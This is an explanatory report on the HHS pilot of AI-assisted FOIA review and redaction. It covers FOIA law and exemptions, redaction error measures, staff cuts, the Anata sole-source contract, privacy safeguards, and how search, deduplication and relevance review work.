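# The HHS "Super Intelligence" pilot for Freedom of Information Act requests

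## What HHS announced, and the law and backlog behind it

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing an AI system that helps its staff answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal agency records. HHS runs Medicare and Medicaid, and its divisions include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their files mix patients' details and companies' trade secrets with material the public is entitled to see, so someone has to read each record and decide what to remove before it is released. In the pilot, software does the first pass of that reading. HHS calls the technology "Super Intelligence" (SI), a term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026. The term does not indicate how capable the system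 is.

HHS described the system in late November 2026 in a short document, *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. The document appeared alongside Radical Transparency, a website HHS (2026) launched on November 24 that gathers tens of thousands of government records in one searchable place. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026) covered both on November 30 as parts of one effort to make the department's FOIA program more efficient and responsive.

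According to the overview, the pilot system covers a request from search to delivery. It takes in records in many formats, identifies duplicates and helps staff decide which records are responsive, meaning within the scope of the request. It then proposes redactions and gives reasoning for each decision. Its newest feature connects to agency record systems so that FOIA staff can run searches themselves. The software speeds up the first-level review, which marks proposed redactions, and HHS analysts judge the proposals in a second-level review. HHS states that its analysts review and approve every suggestion. It gives a few speed and accuracy figures but does not name a vendor.

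The project predates the overview: HHS had already described it in its 2026 report to the Justice Department, which federal agencies file each year on how they run FOIA. HHS wrote that it had begun a pilot of automated review and redaction software built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can interpret a passage in context. Older redaction tools mostly look for patterns, such as nine digits arranged like a Social Security number. A phrase like "the only night nurse at the clinic" has no such pattern but may identify someone, and software has to interpret the phrase to catch it.

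HHS does not connect the two accounts in the overview, but they very probably describe the same project. Both describe automated review and redaction in which the software makes suggestions and FOIA staff decide. In the spring report, HHS mentioned only judgments about responsiveness and exemptions, the legal grounds for withholding. By November it was also describing search and the removal of duplicates. In the spring, HHS expected faster responses and a smaller backlog if testing validated the tool. In November it wrote, without that condition, that the system "will help HHS implement Radical Transparency" and save taxpayers millions of dollars over time, but it did not give the pilot's cost.

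### The name

President Donald Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. On September 29, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces its central passage. As far as the law permits, the executive branch must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and it "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. The rule covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, which is why an overview of redaction software has "SI" in its title.

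The order gave the same technology a new name. The law firm Wiley notes in its client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law: a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. That definition seems broad enough to include an ordinary spam filter. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording until amended, so legal duties that attach to "artificial intelligence" do not lapse because an agency now calls its system SI.

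A new definition may follow. When the order came out, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump had given Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to draft one for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the definition in the statute. The 60 days ended on November 28. Eight days later, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still defined SI with the old statutory wording.

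Outside government, "superintelligence," usually one word without capitals, typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. A chief executive whom Giella interviewed defined it as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that Trump was reusing an existing term of art, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, found that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. HHS describes software that drafts redactions for people to check, and nothing in its overview claims that the software is superintelligent in the stronger sense.

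Other officials have declined to adopt the new term. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that meet or come close to the higher standard. Federal agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times, and an Energy Department announcement that used "AI" in the descriptions of six of its 12 projects. HHS uses only the new term in the overview, but its spring report, which predates the order, uses the old one. Anyone searching the department's documents for the pilot, or writing a FOIA request about it, will need to use both terms.

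### What the law requires

Congress passed FOIA in 1966. Any person, including companies and foreign citizens, can request records without giving a reason. The requester must describe the records well enough for staff to find them and must follow the agency's published rules. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply. It can take ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as when a request covers a very large volume of records or staff must collect them from separate offices.

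In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency must gather and review the documents within the 20 days and tell the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why. Acknowledging the request is not enough, though the copies can follow a little later. Most of the slow work therefore has to happen within the 20 days, and the pilot system is meant to shorten that work.

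The agency may withhold information only under one of nine exemptions, which practitioners cite by number:

1. properly classified information on national defense or foreign policy
2. an agency's internal personnel rules and practices
3. information that another federal statute protects from disclosure
4. trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that came from outside the government
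5. internal government memos and letters that a legal privilege would shield in a lawsuit, such as advice given before a decision
6. personnel, medical and similar files, where release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy
7. law enforcement records, where release would cause one of six listed harms; 7(C), for example, covers personal privacy
8. reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions
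9. geological information about wells

HHS's overview names privacy and commercial information or trade secrets, which correspond mainly to Exemptions 6 and 4, and groups everything else under other reasons consistent with the statute. Those two exemptions suit a department that holds many medical files and company submissions. Some of the information they cover, such as a home address, is also recognizable from the document alone. Exemption 5 is harder for both people and machines to apply. Whether a memo is protected advice depends on who wrote it, for whom, and whether the decision it discussed had already been made, and the memo may not include any of that information.

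Even when information falls under an exemption, the law has since 2016 let an agency withhold it only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In guidance from 2024, which HHS says it still follows, the department tells its FOIA staff to identify the specific harm and connect it directly and meaningfully to the information they want to withhold. All of its FOIA offices now confirm in their response letters that they considered foreseeable harm. So even if software correctly labels a paragraph as pre-decisional advice, someone must still identify the harm they foresee from releasing it before the department can black it out.

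If only part of a record is exempt, the statute also requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part and, normally, to mark the exemption where it made the deletion. A proposed redaction therefore needs both a boundary and a legal ground, and either can be wrong on its own.

A requester who disagrees with the result has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which has 20 working days to rule. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in federal district court, where the judge reviews the matter afresh and the agency must justify what it withheld. A requester can go to court sooner if the agency misses its deadline. A judge can allow an agency more time in exceptional circumstances, but under a 1996 amendment a predictable load of requests does not count as exceptional unless the agency shows reasonable progress in reducing its backlog. HHS therefore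 has a legal reason, as well as political ones, to show that its backlog is shrinking.

### Missed redactions and over-redactions

Two measures from information retrieval, the study of search systems, distinguish the kinds of mistakes redaction software can make. *Recall* is the share of the items the software should find that it does find. *Precision* is the share of the items it flags that are correct.

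Suppose a batch of emails holds 100 passages that the agency should withhold. The software marks 120 passages, and 90 of those are among the 100. Its recall is 90/100, or 90 percent, and its precision is 90/120, or 75 percent. The 10 protected passages it left visible are missed redactions. The other 30 passages it marked are over-redactions, information that the law requires the agency to release. If the batch holds 2,000 passages altogether, these 40 mistakes amount to an error rate of 2 percent, even though the software missed one protected passage in ten. The error rate of under 5 percent that HHS reports for its pilot is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what HHS counted.

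High recall is easy to achieve on its own, since software that blacked out every line would have 100 percent recall but release nothing. Achieving high recall and high precision together is harder, because tuning a system to flag more doubtful passages usually raises recall but lowers precision.

Missed redactions and over-redactions harm different people. A missed redaction can expose a patient or a whistleblower who had no part in the request and may never learn of it, and the agency cannot take the record back once it is on someone else's computer. An over-redaction harms the requester, who can appeal but has to argue for the release of text they cannot see. An agency that fears missed redactions more, as most probably do, will lean toward withholding. FOIA, however, presumes openness, and HHS writes that its offices err on the side of openness when in doubt. Only a measurement of the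 pilot system's precision can show whether it does the same.

The two measures also apply to search and responsiveness, where low recall means that relevant records never reach a reviewer. A human check of the proposed redactions cannot fix this, because the analyst sees only the records selected in the earlier steps.

### The backlog and the staff cuts

A FOIA request is backlogged when it is still open after its legal deadline. Requests across the government rose 25 percent to a record in fiscal year 2024, California Insider reported, and reached a new record of about 1.7 million in fiscal 2025.

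HHS acknowledged in the technology chapter of its 2026 report, last reviewed in May, that it had not posted its data for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025, and attributed this to the move to a new tracking system. When asked for the raw data behind its annual reports, it linked only the data for fiscal 2024. The missing quarter ran from July through September 2025, the first summer after the department had dismissed much of its FOIA staff. Data from that period would be the most useful for judging whether software deserves credit for any later improvement.

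The dismissals on April 1, 2025, were part of a cut of 10,000 jobs under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Current and former staff, speaking anonymously for fear of retribution, said that some public records teams at the CDC, the FDA, the NIH and other agencies had been eliminated entirely, according to a report carried by MPR News (2025). Officials cited in CBS News' *RFK Jr. purges CDC and FDA's public records teams, despite "transparency" promises* said that the CDC's FOIA office lost all of its workers and that the FDA lost two-thirds of its records request staff, keeping 50. Those figures imply that the FDA had employed roughly 150.

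KFF Health News reported in *Firings at Federal Health Agencies Decimate Offices That Release Public Records* that transparency advocates and health experts expected slower access to records about illnesses, faulty products and safety lapses at health facilities. A May 2025 letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website warned that the closures would add to an already significant backlog. It also noted that the files are sensitive. The Administration for Children and Families, one of the affected agencies, includes the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which keeps extensive records on unaccompanied children. Having fewer experienced reviewers increases the risk of wrongly releasing or withholding such records, and of delay.

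Kennedy had promised "radical transparency" before the cuts, and he answered the criticism with two pledges. At a press conference on April 22, 2025, he said he would restore the production of records, according to a Daily Caller News Foundation story that Blutstein (2025) excerpted in *FOIA News* the next day. The Foundation traced the slowdown to a restructuring that began on March 27 and merged several FOIA offices into one. Kennedy also pledged to create a website with past requests and the documents released in response, so that "people don't have to do it again and again." That would go beyond the statute, which requires agencies to post released records once they have had three requests for them or expect more. In April 2026, Mother Jones (2026) explained why it was suing Kennedy and reported that the department's Radical Transparency page had information on only five topics. The searchable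 website launched in November 2026.

On the first pledge, HHS mostly described consolidation in its spring report. The Office of the Secretary, the department's headquarters, took over FOIA work for the CDC, the Administration for Children and Families and the Administration for Community Living. HHS also planned to move six of its nine FOIA centers, including the NIH's, onto a single tracking system during 2026. It presented the consolidation as a way to streamline operations and improve service, and also cited investments in staffing. A merged office with good software may handle more requests than the old ones did, or the software may be making up for lost staff. In the November overview, HHS blames past delays on manual tasks and does not mention the layoffs. Its figures measure how fast the system processes pages, not how long requesters wait.

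It is also unclear how much of the department's FOIA work the pilot could cover. In the spring report, HHS placed it in the Office of the Secretary. Nearly 60 percent of the department's requests go to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) instead, so the pilot would not reach them unless HHS has since extended it there. CMS expanded its FOIA staff and set a goal of keeping its backlog at or below 10 percent of its total caseload in fiscal 2025. It has also been building its own AI tool with its technology office. HHS describes that tool as a proof of concept for exemptions 4, 6 and 7(C), and planned to have analysts start testing it in early fiscal 2026.

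## The company, the contract and the handling of personal data

In September 2025 HHS bought AI redaction software from Anata Inc., a New York start-up, for $3,678,300. That software is probably all or part of the system the department described in November 2026. HHS names no vendor in its overview, so the link is an inference from contract records, the spring FOIA report and an internal privacy assessment. The assessment also has the most detail about where the records go and who can see them.

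### A contract without competition

HHS announced the purchase on September 23, 2025, in a sole-source notice, a public statement that an agency intends to buy from one company without inviting competing bids. HHS (2025) argued that only Anata could do the job because the company had exclusive rights to a redaction engine, built on its own large language models, that could recognize personal details, health information, law enforcement material and FOIA exemptions by their meaning. HHS said its market research had found that rival products were not accurate enough, did not meet its security requirements or could not be ready in time.

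The argument from exclusive rights is weak. Most software companies have exclusive rights to their own product, so having them shows only that nobody else could sell Anata's engine. The comparison with rivals matters more, but HHS did not name the rivals or give an accuracy threshold. It wrote that Anata's software had outperformed "manual, rule-based, or template-driven alternatives" in demonstrations. Those are older methods, and HHS did not mention a demonstration against another tool built on a language model.

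HHS also acknowledged that the system "has not been successfully deployed in similar federal environments", though it said private organizations had used it in comparable settings. FOIA covers only federal agencies, so work for private clients would not normally have tested whether the software could apply FOIA's exemptions to real requests. Yet in the same notice HHS called Anata the only vendor it had found with "demonstrated FOIA-specific redaction expertise", without explaining where Anata had demonstrated it.

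The company had little time to build a track record. According to HigherGov's *Anata*, a profile on a commercial site that compiles federal contract data, it dates from January 2025 and registered as a federal contractor that July. The profile describes an "AI-powered automation platform" for complex information workflows and does not mention FOIA, redaction or government records. Neither the profile nor the notice describes the staff, who may have brought years of experience from elsewhere.

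Finally, HHS argued that its backlog and exposure to lawsuits made the work too urgent for "even limited competition". In its spring 2026 report, HHS said that its backlog had grown by 65 percent in fiscal 2025, when it received about 55,000 requests, the most since fiscal 2013. The average time to process a simple request had doubled, from 24 days to 50. The department was defending about 200 FOIA lawsuits, mostly because it had not given a substantive answer within the legal deadline. The Office of the Secretary alone had 100 active cases, up from nearly 40 in fiscal 2022.

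The lawsuits had been building up for three years, however, so they were not a sudden emergency. HHS also blamed the larger backlog mainly on litigation and on the number and complexity of requests. It did not cite a loss of staff, which the Justice Department's form listed as a possible cause, although it had dismissed much of its FOIA staff halfway through that fiscal year.

The dates suggest that HHS had settled on Anata before other companies could object. Companies had until September 30 to respond to the notice, but HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 75P00125C00030* (2025) lists a start date one day earlier, September 29. The contract record was last modified on September 25, so HHS had apparently entered the award within two days of posting the notice. HHS (2025) had also settled on a price of exactly $3,678,300, according to a summary of the notice on Sweetspot, another contract-data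 site. The federal fiscal year ends on September 30, when agencies lose the right to commit many of their annual funds. That could explain the hurry, but HHS did not give it as a reason.

The contract ran for seven months, to April 29, 2026. HHS agreed to pay a fixed price, which averaged about $525,000 a month, regardless of Anata's costs. HigherGov lists one bid and no subcontractors. It gives the legal basis as the rule that lets an agency skip competition when only one company can supply what it needs.

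### The link to the November pilot

HHS titled the contract "FOIA Backlog Reduction Pilot: AI/LLM-Based Automated Review and Redaction System". In the backlog chapter of its spring report, HHS wrote that the FOIA office in the Office of the Secretary was piloting an "AI/LLM-based automated review and redaction system" to reduce its backlog. Because the phrase and the purpose match, the contract and the report probably describe the same pilot.

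HHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026), approved on July 2, connects Anata to the same office. It describes an "Anata AI Redaction Suite" that supports the department's FOIA office, and it lists the head of the FOIA division in the Office of the Secretary as the contact. The suite suggests redactions and exemptions based on a document's context and on HHS guidance, and people decide whether to accept them. In November HHS attributed the same features to the pilot system. The Anata suite therefore very probably does the pilot's redaction work.

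There is less evidence that Anata supplied the rest of the pilot system. HHS calls the system an "end-to-end" solution that also searches for records and identifies duplicates, but neither the notice nor the assessment describes Anata's software as doing this. Other companies sell tools for both tasks. HHS says CMS uses Microsoft Purview and Relativity to search email and remove duplicates. The pilot system could combine Anata's redaction software with someone else's search tool, or Anata could have added the missing functions after July.

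It is also unclear under what agreement the work continued after the contract ended on April 29, 2026. HHS approved the privacy assessment two months later and still called the system a pilot in November. HigherGov's record of the contract, captured in late 2025, listed no option to extend it. Sweetspot's *ANATA INC* showed a single federal award in May 2026, with the total still at $3,678,300.

Several arrangements would fit these records. HHS could have extended Anata's contract without changing the total. It could have signed a new contract after May, or bought through a reseller, in which case the award would appear under the reseller's name. Or it may not have needed a new contract, because HHS's notice classified the purchase under a code for business software with a perpetual license, which would let it keep using the product after the contract ended. The contract itself carries a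 different code, R499, which agencies use for miscellaneous professional services. If R499 is accurate, HHS was paying at least partly for people's work and would have needed another agreement to continue it.

### Whether FRED is the same system

Two months before HHS published its overview, *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarized a Washington Post investigation into federal agencies' use of AI to redact records. The Post reported that HHS was developing its own tool, FRED, with an unnamed contractor.

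FRED could be HHS's name for the pilot system, with Anata as the contractor, because the department, task and timing match. But HHS does not use the name in the November overview, the privacy assessment or the technology and backlog chapters of its spring report. In the assessment, it uses the abbreviation AWRS, for "Anata Web Redaction Suite".

FRED could instead be the proof of concept at CMS, but that is a slightly worse match because HHS does not mention a contractor when describing that tool. FRED could also be a third tool that HHS has not otherwise described. The name alone is not enough to identify the pilot's vendor.

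### A record's path through the Anata suite

Federal agencies write privacy assessments to show what personal information a system holds and how they protect it. HHS marked the assessment for the Anata suite as not for public release, but a copy is on the HHS website. The assessment covers only that suite, so it applies to the November pilot only to the extent that the two are the same.

HHS uploads each record to the suite, and the software checks the file's extension, size and binary signature. The signature is the file's first few bytes, which show its actual type. Checking the signature makes it harder to upload a malicious program disguised as a PDF.

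The suite runs entirely in the department's Microsoft Azure tenant, its own separate account on Microsoft's cloud, on a private network that nobody can reach directly from the public internet. Backups go to more than one location but stay within Azure. If the description is complete, the language model, which HHS does not name, must also run inside the tenant, since the records would otherwise have to leave it for analysis.

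Reviewers need a government computer and must connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link to the department's network. They then sign in with their HHS account, which fails unless an administrator has given that account a role in the suite. Five failed attempts within five minutes lock the account for 15 minutes, and a session ends after 15 minutes without activity. Reviewers can open only the records assigned to them, but they see those in full because they have to read a page to judge what to remove from it.

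To process a record, the suite extracts its text and creates *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a model computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can compare two lists by treating them as arrows and measuring the angle between them, with a smaller angle indicating closer meaning. "She was treated for depression" and "the patient's psychiatric history" have no words in common, so a keyword search for one would miss the other, but their embeddings should be fairly close.

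HHS does not explain what the suite uses embeddings for. Developers commonly use them to find related passages or to look up the guidance that applies to a given paragraph. People can't read an embedding, but the right software can sometimes reconstruct part of the original text from it, so it needs protection too. HHS's rules for keeping and destroying personal information cover embeddings. HHS treats them, the extracted text and short-lived working copies as temporary material under a federal records schedule, but does not say how many days it keeps them.

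The language model then suggests what to redact and under which exemption. Reviewers can accept or change its suggestions and add their own. The suite applies the final redactions to the copy HHS prepares for release.

The suite encrypts records in storage and as they travel between its parts. It uses AES-256, a standard method with 256-bit keys that Azure manages, and encrypts stored files twice. This protects the records from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the traffic, but not from someone who has permission to open them.

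### Who can see the records, and what stays in the logs

HHS lists four groups with access to personal information in the suite: users, administrators, developers and contractors. It explains why legal reviewers and HHS officials need this access but gives no reason for developers. HHS also says that "Anata HHS contractors" receive training for their "system support and review responsibilities". Some of the people who check the software's first proposals may therefore work for Anata, which would fit the professional services code on the contract. This would be consistent with the overview, where HHS writes that "human analysts" review and approve every suggestion but mentions its own analysts only at the second-level review.

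Anata also records about 10 percent of user sessions, and every session in which an error occurs, so that developers can replay them to diagnose bugs. Session replay tools generally reconstruct what a user saw and clicked, and these users view unredacted records. HHS classifies the technology as not collecting personal information. That would be correct if the recordings masked the text of the documents, but HHS does not mention any masking.

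A separate set of internal logs tracks the software's suggestions and the reviewers' actions, and can include the exact words that a reviewer redacted. HHS keeps these logs for 18 months. Other logs go to the department's central monitoring tools. These record only actions, such as a user opening a document or changing a redaction, and leave out the redacted text.

The internal logs carry a particular risk because a log of redacted text would collect thousands of details, such as Social Security numbers, that reviewers had decided the public should not see. In the original file, a thief might have to search 500 pages to find a single Social Security number.

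HHS could also use the same logs to measure how well the software works, by counting how often reviewers removed a redaction it proposed or added one it missed. But the logs may not last as long as the disputes they could help settle. HHS keeps the official case file for six years after its final action on a request, or three years after the courts finish with it, whichever is later. For much of that time, it could have the redacted pages but no log of how the software and the reviewer arrived at them.

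HHS left some basic questions about security and control unanswered. It reported that the suite has, or is covered by, an authorization to operate, the formal approval a federal system needs before it handles real data. But it left blank the approval date and whether the agency or a contractor operates the system, and it marked the security category as "Not Rated". Asked who owns the data, HHS answered "Both", meaning the agency and the contractor, though it wrote later in the same document that "HHS owns the records". The contractor's share might be limited to technical data about the software, but HHS does not specify.

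### Personal data for testing, but not for training

In July 2026 the suite was still in the "Test" phase, and HHS estimated that it held personal information about at least a million people. They include patients, people who filed complaints, government employees and members of the public. The information can include medical records, passport numbers, criminal records and biometric identifiers. HHS does not explain how it reached the estimate, which is high for a test, but a few large spreadsheets of patients or claims could account for most of it.

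HHS also uses these people's information to evaluate how accurately, efficiently and reliably the software suggests exemptions. It has good reason to test on real records, because invented ones would probably be tidier, and a tool that did well on them could still fail on a scanned letter or a badly formatted email. But the people in the records did not agree to this use. HHS writes that the suite does not notify them or ask for their consent, and that any duty to do so rests with the programs that first collected the records.

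HHS added the explanation of testing to the assessment during the department's own review. On June 8 a reviewer pointed out that a risk checklist submitted with the draft listed testing as a use of personal information, and asked the drafting team to describe the testing. The reviewer also asked whether HHS would train the AI on personal information. The team answered in the final version that the AI tools "will not be trained using PII [personally identifiable information] collected in the system".

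Testing a model on a record involves having it process the record and scoring the result, which leaves the model unchanged. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the model can memorize passages from its training data and later reproduce them for someone else. A promise not to train on patients' files therefore offers real protection, even if the same files are used for testing.

The promise seems to conflict with the sole-source notice, in which HHS wrote that Anata's technology "is trained on specialized, HHS-specific records and data sets". Both statements could be true if Anata trained its models before the pilot on records that HHS had already released. Those records are public and often show both the redactions and the exemptions cited for them. Training on them would explain how a company with no earlier federal contract had HHS records to use. HHS may instead have used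 "trained" loosely, to describe software that looks up the department's guidance as it works, without changing the underlying model. Or the plan may have changed between September 2025 and June 2026.

Whichever explanation is right, the promise covers only personal information collected in the suite. It does not cover data that Anata obtained elsewhere, or a company's trade secrets and internal advice to the secretary, which can be just as sensitive without identifying anyone. It also does not rule out training on records after someone has removed the personal details. HHS could resolve most of this by publishing the contract's terms on data use.

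### A privacy assessment narrower than the pilot

When asked how the suite uses AI, HHS named one "known" use, in which the software analyzes records and suggests what to redact and under which exemption. In November, the department described a pilot system that also uses AI in searching, finding duplicates and deciding which records are responsive.

The pilot's growth after July explains only part of the difference. HHS described the connection to agency record systems as newly launched in November, so the assessment could not have covered it as a working feature. But HHS had written in its spring report, last reviewed on May 6, that the pilot would test how well AI makes "responsiveness determinations". That was almost two months before it approved an assessment that mentions only redaction. Either other software was making those judgments, or the assessment left out a use HHS had already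 made public.

The connection to record systems matters most for privacy. In the process HHS described in July, the suite held records that the department had chosen to upload for a FOIA request. With a direct connection, FOIA staff can search the files of people who have nothing to do with any request. HHS does not say in the overview which record systems it has connected, whether the Anata suite connects to them, or what limits apply to the searches.

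The change could also affect how the Privacy Act of 1974 applies. Many of its requirements, including public notice, apply when an agency retrieves records by a person's name, number or other identifier. In July HHS answered that it did not retrieve records in the suite this way, but a FOIA officer looking for one official's emails or one patient's complaint would naturally search by name. If such searches now run through the suite, HHS would need to reconsider that answer, although its original record systems may already have the required notices.

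HHS promised to update the assessment for any future AI use that introduces new privacy risks. The November overview does not mention an update. The next scheduled assessment is due on July 1, 2029.

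## Searching for records, removing duplicates and judging relevance

Before the software can propose redactions, FOIA staff have to find the records, remove duplicates and decide which of the rest the requester asked for. Losses at these steps compound. If a search finds 90 percent of the responsive records and staff keep 85 percent of those as relevant, the requester can get at most about 77 percent of what they asked for, even before redactions.

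HHS's overview describes each of these steps in a sentence or less. Similar tools for lawsuits are much better documented because lawyers have used software to sort large document collections, a practice known as e-discovery, for more than a decade.

### Searching agency records

HHS says it has "just launched" a link to agency record systems that lets FOIA staff run searches themselves, but it does not name the systems. Email is the most likely candidate, because HHS had already tried to speed up email searches. In its report on 2024, HHS described a new electronic form that FOIA staff in the Office of the Secretary could use to ask the chief information officer's office to search email, a step that a direct link would make unnecessary.

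A search starts with the requester's description, such as "emails between the CDC director's office and vaccine makers in March 2026". Traditionally, a FOIA officer sends that description to the offices likely to have the records, and employees look through their own files. They know things an outsider doesn't, such as a project's nickname or the shared folder where the final version ended up. But they are busy, they may read the request narrowly, and some have a reason to overlook an embarrassing email. They may also each search differently.

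With a direct link, one officer can run the same query across every connected mailbox and keep a log of it. But the officer may not know the nickname, and the query would miss anything HHS hasn't connected, such as paper files, text messages on a personal phone and databases outside the link. The best approach is probably to ask the people involved where the records are and what words they used, then run the search centrally.

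The search can work in two main ways. A keyword search returns every record that contains the chosen words, such as "recall" with either "infant" or "baby", and anyone can repeat it and get the same set. It misses records that use a synonym, an abbreviation or a misspelling, and scanned pages whose text no one has extracted. A semantic search uses embeddings to compare meanings, so it can find "the formula made newborns sick" without the word "infant". However, it may do poorly on exact strings such as a contract number, and its ranking has no natural cutoff, so someone has to choose where to stop. Many products combine the two. HHS has not disclosed which kind its link uses.

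The Anata suite has some search function of its own. HHS wrote in its July privacy assessment that the suite's website remembers users' search filters. These filters probably apply to searches of records that staff have already loaded, which is a much smaller task than finding records in the department's files.

### What counts as a reasonable search

Under *Weisberg v. Department of Justice*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, an agency defending a FOIA search must show beyond material doubt that the search was reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents. The court looks at the method more than the result, so the agency doesn't have to find every record, and a requester can't win just by pointing to one it missed. As evidence, agencies usually submit a sworn statement about where they looked and how.

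Judges examine those choices separately. *Court opinions issued Mar. 14, 2025* (Mulvey, 2025) summarizes a ruling in which a judge accepted the FBI's search terms but rejected its cut-off date. The FBI had looked only for records up to the date of its first search, and the judge held that it should have used the date of its second. The judge also found fault with the FBI's assurance that it had searched all the files likely to contain responsive material.

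An agency can lose a case because of poor search terms alone. Accuracy in Media, an advocacy group, had asked the CIA for records showing whether American service members imprisoned or missing since the Vietnam War were still alive in Laos or Vietnam. Judge Millett (2025), writing for the appeals court, found that the CIA had cut its search terms so short that it had no good reason to expect them to find the records. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

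The choice of record systems matters most for the pilot's new link. In *Oglesby v. Department of the Army* (1990), the same court held that an agency cannot limit its search to one record system if others are likely to have the information. With a link that makes email easy to search, a busy office could search only email, even when the request obviously also calls for a grants database or a laboratory's files.

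Semantic search also makes the sworn statement harder to write, because there may be no list of terms to give the judge. *AI Meets FOIA Law*, a one-page proposal from March 2026, recommends that an AI system record the method and scope of each search, including the specific terms and every record system it covered, and explain in writing why the search was reasonable. For a semantic search, the equivalent of the terms would be the exact query, the model version and the score below which the software left records out. Another person could use these details to rerun the search and see what changed.

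Better search might at least reduce disputes over which keywords to use. In *FOIA's Future*, Baron and Wilczek (2026) found that requesters and agency staff often remain stuck in these disputes, some of which end up in court. They quote a judge's 2018 remark that "FOIA requests are not a game of Battleship", meaning that a requester should not have to guess the exact phrase in a record to get it.

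### Removing duplicates

An email sent to 30 people can exist in 31 mailboxes, and a central search may return every copy. In the overview, HHS says only that the pilot system "identifies duplicate records". HHS does not say whether the software deletes the extra copies, hides them or groups them for a person to check.

The simplest method finds exact copies. Software runs each file through a hash function, a formula that turns any amount of data into a short string. One common version, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Identical files produce identical strings, but the string changes if even a comma does. The software can compare millions of files by their strings and keep one file from each matching set. The chance that two different files produce the same string by accident is negligible.

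When exact matching fails, it usually leaves duplicates in. An email and a scan of its printout have the same words but different data, so their hashes differ. Even copies of one email in two mailboxes can differ in technical details. E-discovery tools therefore often hash only selected fields, such as the sender, recipients, date, subject, text and attachments. If those fields leave out blind-copied recipients, the software may discard the only copy that shows someone was blind-copied. A tool should also record which mailbox each copy came from, since the requester may want to know whether the secretary received a warning as well as what it said.

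Near-duplicate matching looks for records whose text is almost the same. One common method breaks two texts into overlapping runs of words, then divides the number of distinct runs they share by the total number of distinct runs in the two texts combined.

Suppose an FDA scientist emails a 200-word summary of a drug's side effects to two managers. One forwards it to the director unchanged. The other forwards it with one more sentence at the end: "The company knew about these deaths in March." Leaving aside the email headers, and assuming that no run repeats, the comparison goes like this:

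- The original has 198 three-word runs.
- The version with the extra sentence has 208 words and 206 runs.
- The two share 198 runs out of 206, so their similarity is 198/206, or 96 percent.

Exact matching would keep both emails because their hashes differ. Near-duplicate matching at a 90 percent threshold would group them. If the software then shows a reviewer both versions with the difference highlighted, it saves time and draws attention to the most important sentence. But if it keeps only one email from each group and picks the shorter one, the requester never learns that the company knew.

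A stricter threshold would not reliably solve this, because the score measures how much text changed, not how much the change matters. In a 2,000-word thread, the same eight words would leave the two versions 99.6 percent similar. Some tools instead keep the longest email in a thread, assuming it quotes all the earlier ones. This works unless the thread splits because two people reply to the same message. Neither reply then contains the other, so the software has to keep both.

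Grouping too little also causes problems. If the software treats two copies of a paragraph as unrelated, one reviewer may black out a patient's name while another leaves it visible. Grouping near-duplicates lets staff redact them consistently, so the method is worth using to organize records even if nobody trusts it to delete them.

### Ranking records by relevance

Staff now have records that may match the request, and someone must decide which ones do. HHS says the pilot system "assists with responsiveness review" but does not say how.

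Lawyers have used machine learning to judge whether documents are relevant since the early 2010s, a practice called technology-assisted review. Reviewers first mark some documents as relevant or not. The software learns which words and patterns distinguish the two groups, then scores the remaining documents. Reviewers read the highest-scoring ones, and the software uses their decisions to update its model. This repeats until few relevant documents turn up.

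A large language model can start without those examples. A person describes in plain language what the requester wants, and the model scores each document against the description, often with a reason and a quotation. Relativity's aiR for Review, a widely used commercial tool, scores documents from 0 (junk) to 4 (highly relevant), with 2 for borderline cases. HHS says its pilot system gives reasoning for every decision, which suggests that it uses a language model at this step too.

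Someone has to choose a relevance cut-off. A lower one finds more of the relevant records but gives staff more irrelevant ones to read. A model can also miss relevant records if the description it is given is too narrow. If a FOIA officer turns a request about "vaccine injuries" into instructions to find confirmed injuries, the model may follow them correctly and discard every report of an unconfirmed injury.

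Jason Baron is a professor at the University of Maryland and a member of the National Archives' FOIA advisory committee. In *Using AI in providing greater access to the U.S. government's email*, Baron (2025) argued for using technology-assisted review to find and review public records more efficiently and with less human error, according to a summary in the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025). He also explored whether tools like ChatGPT could help staff write clearer explanations for withholding information. The volume of email is a strong argument for his proposal. The National Archives has 634 million White House emails, and as Baron and Wilczek point out, less than 1 percent are open to the public, largely because archivists screen them by hand.

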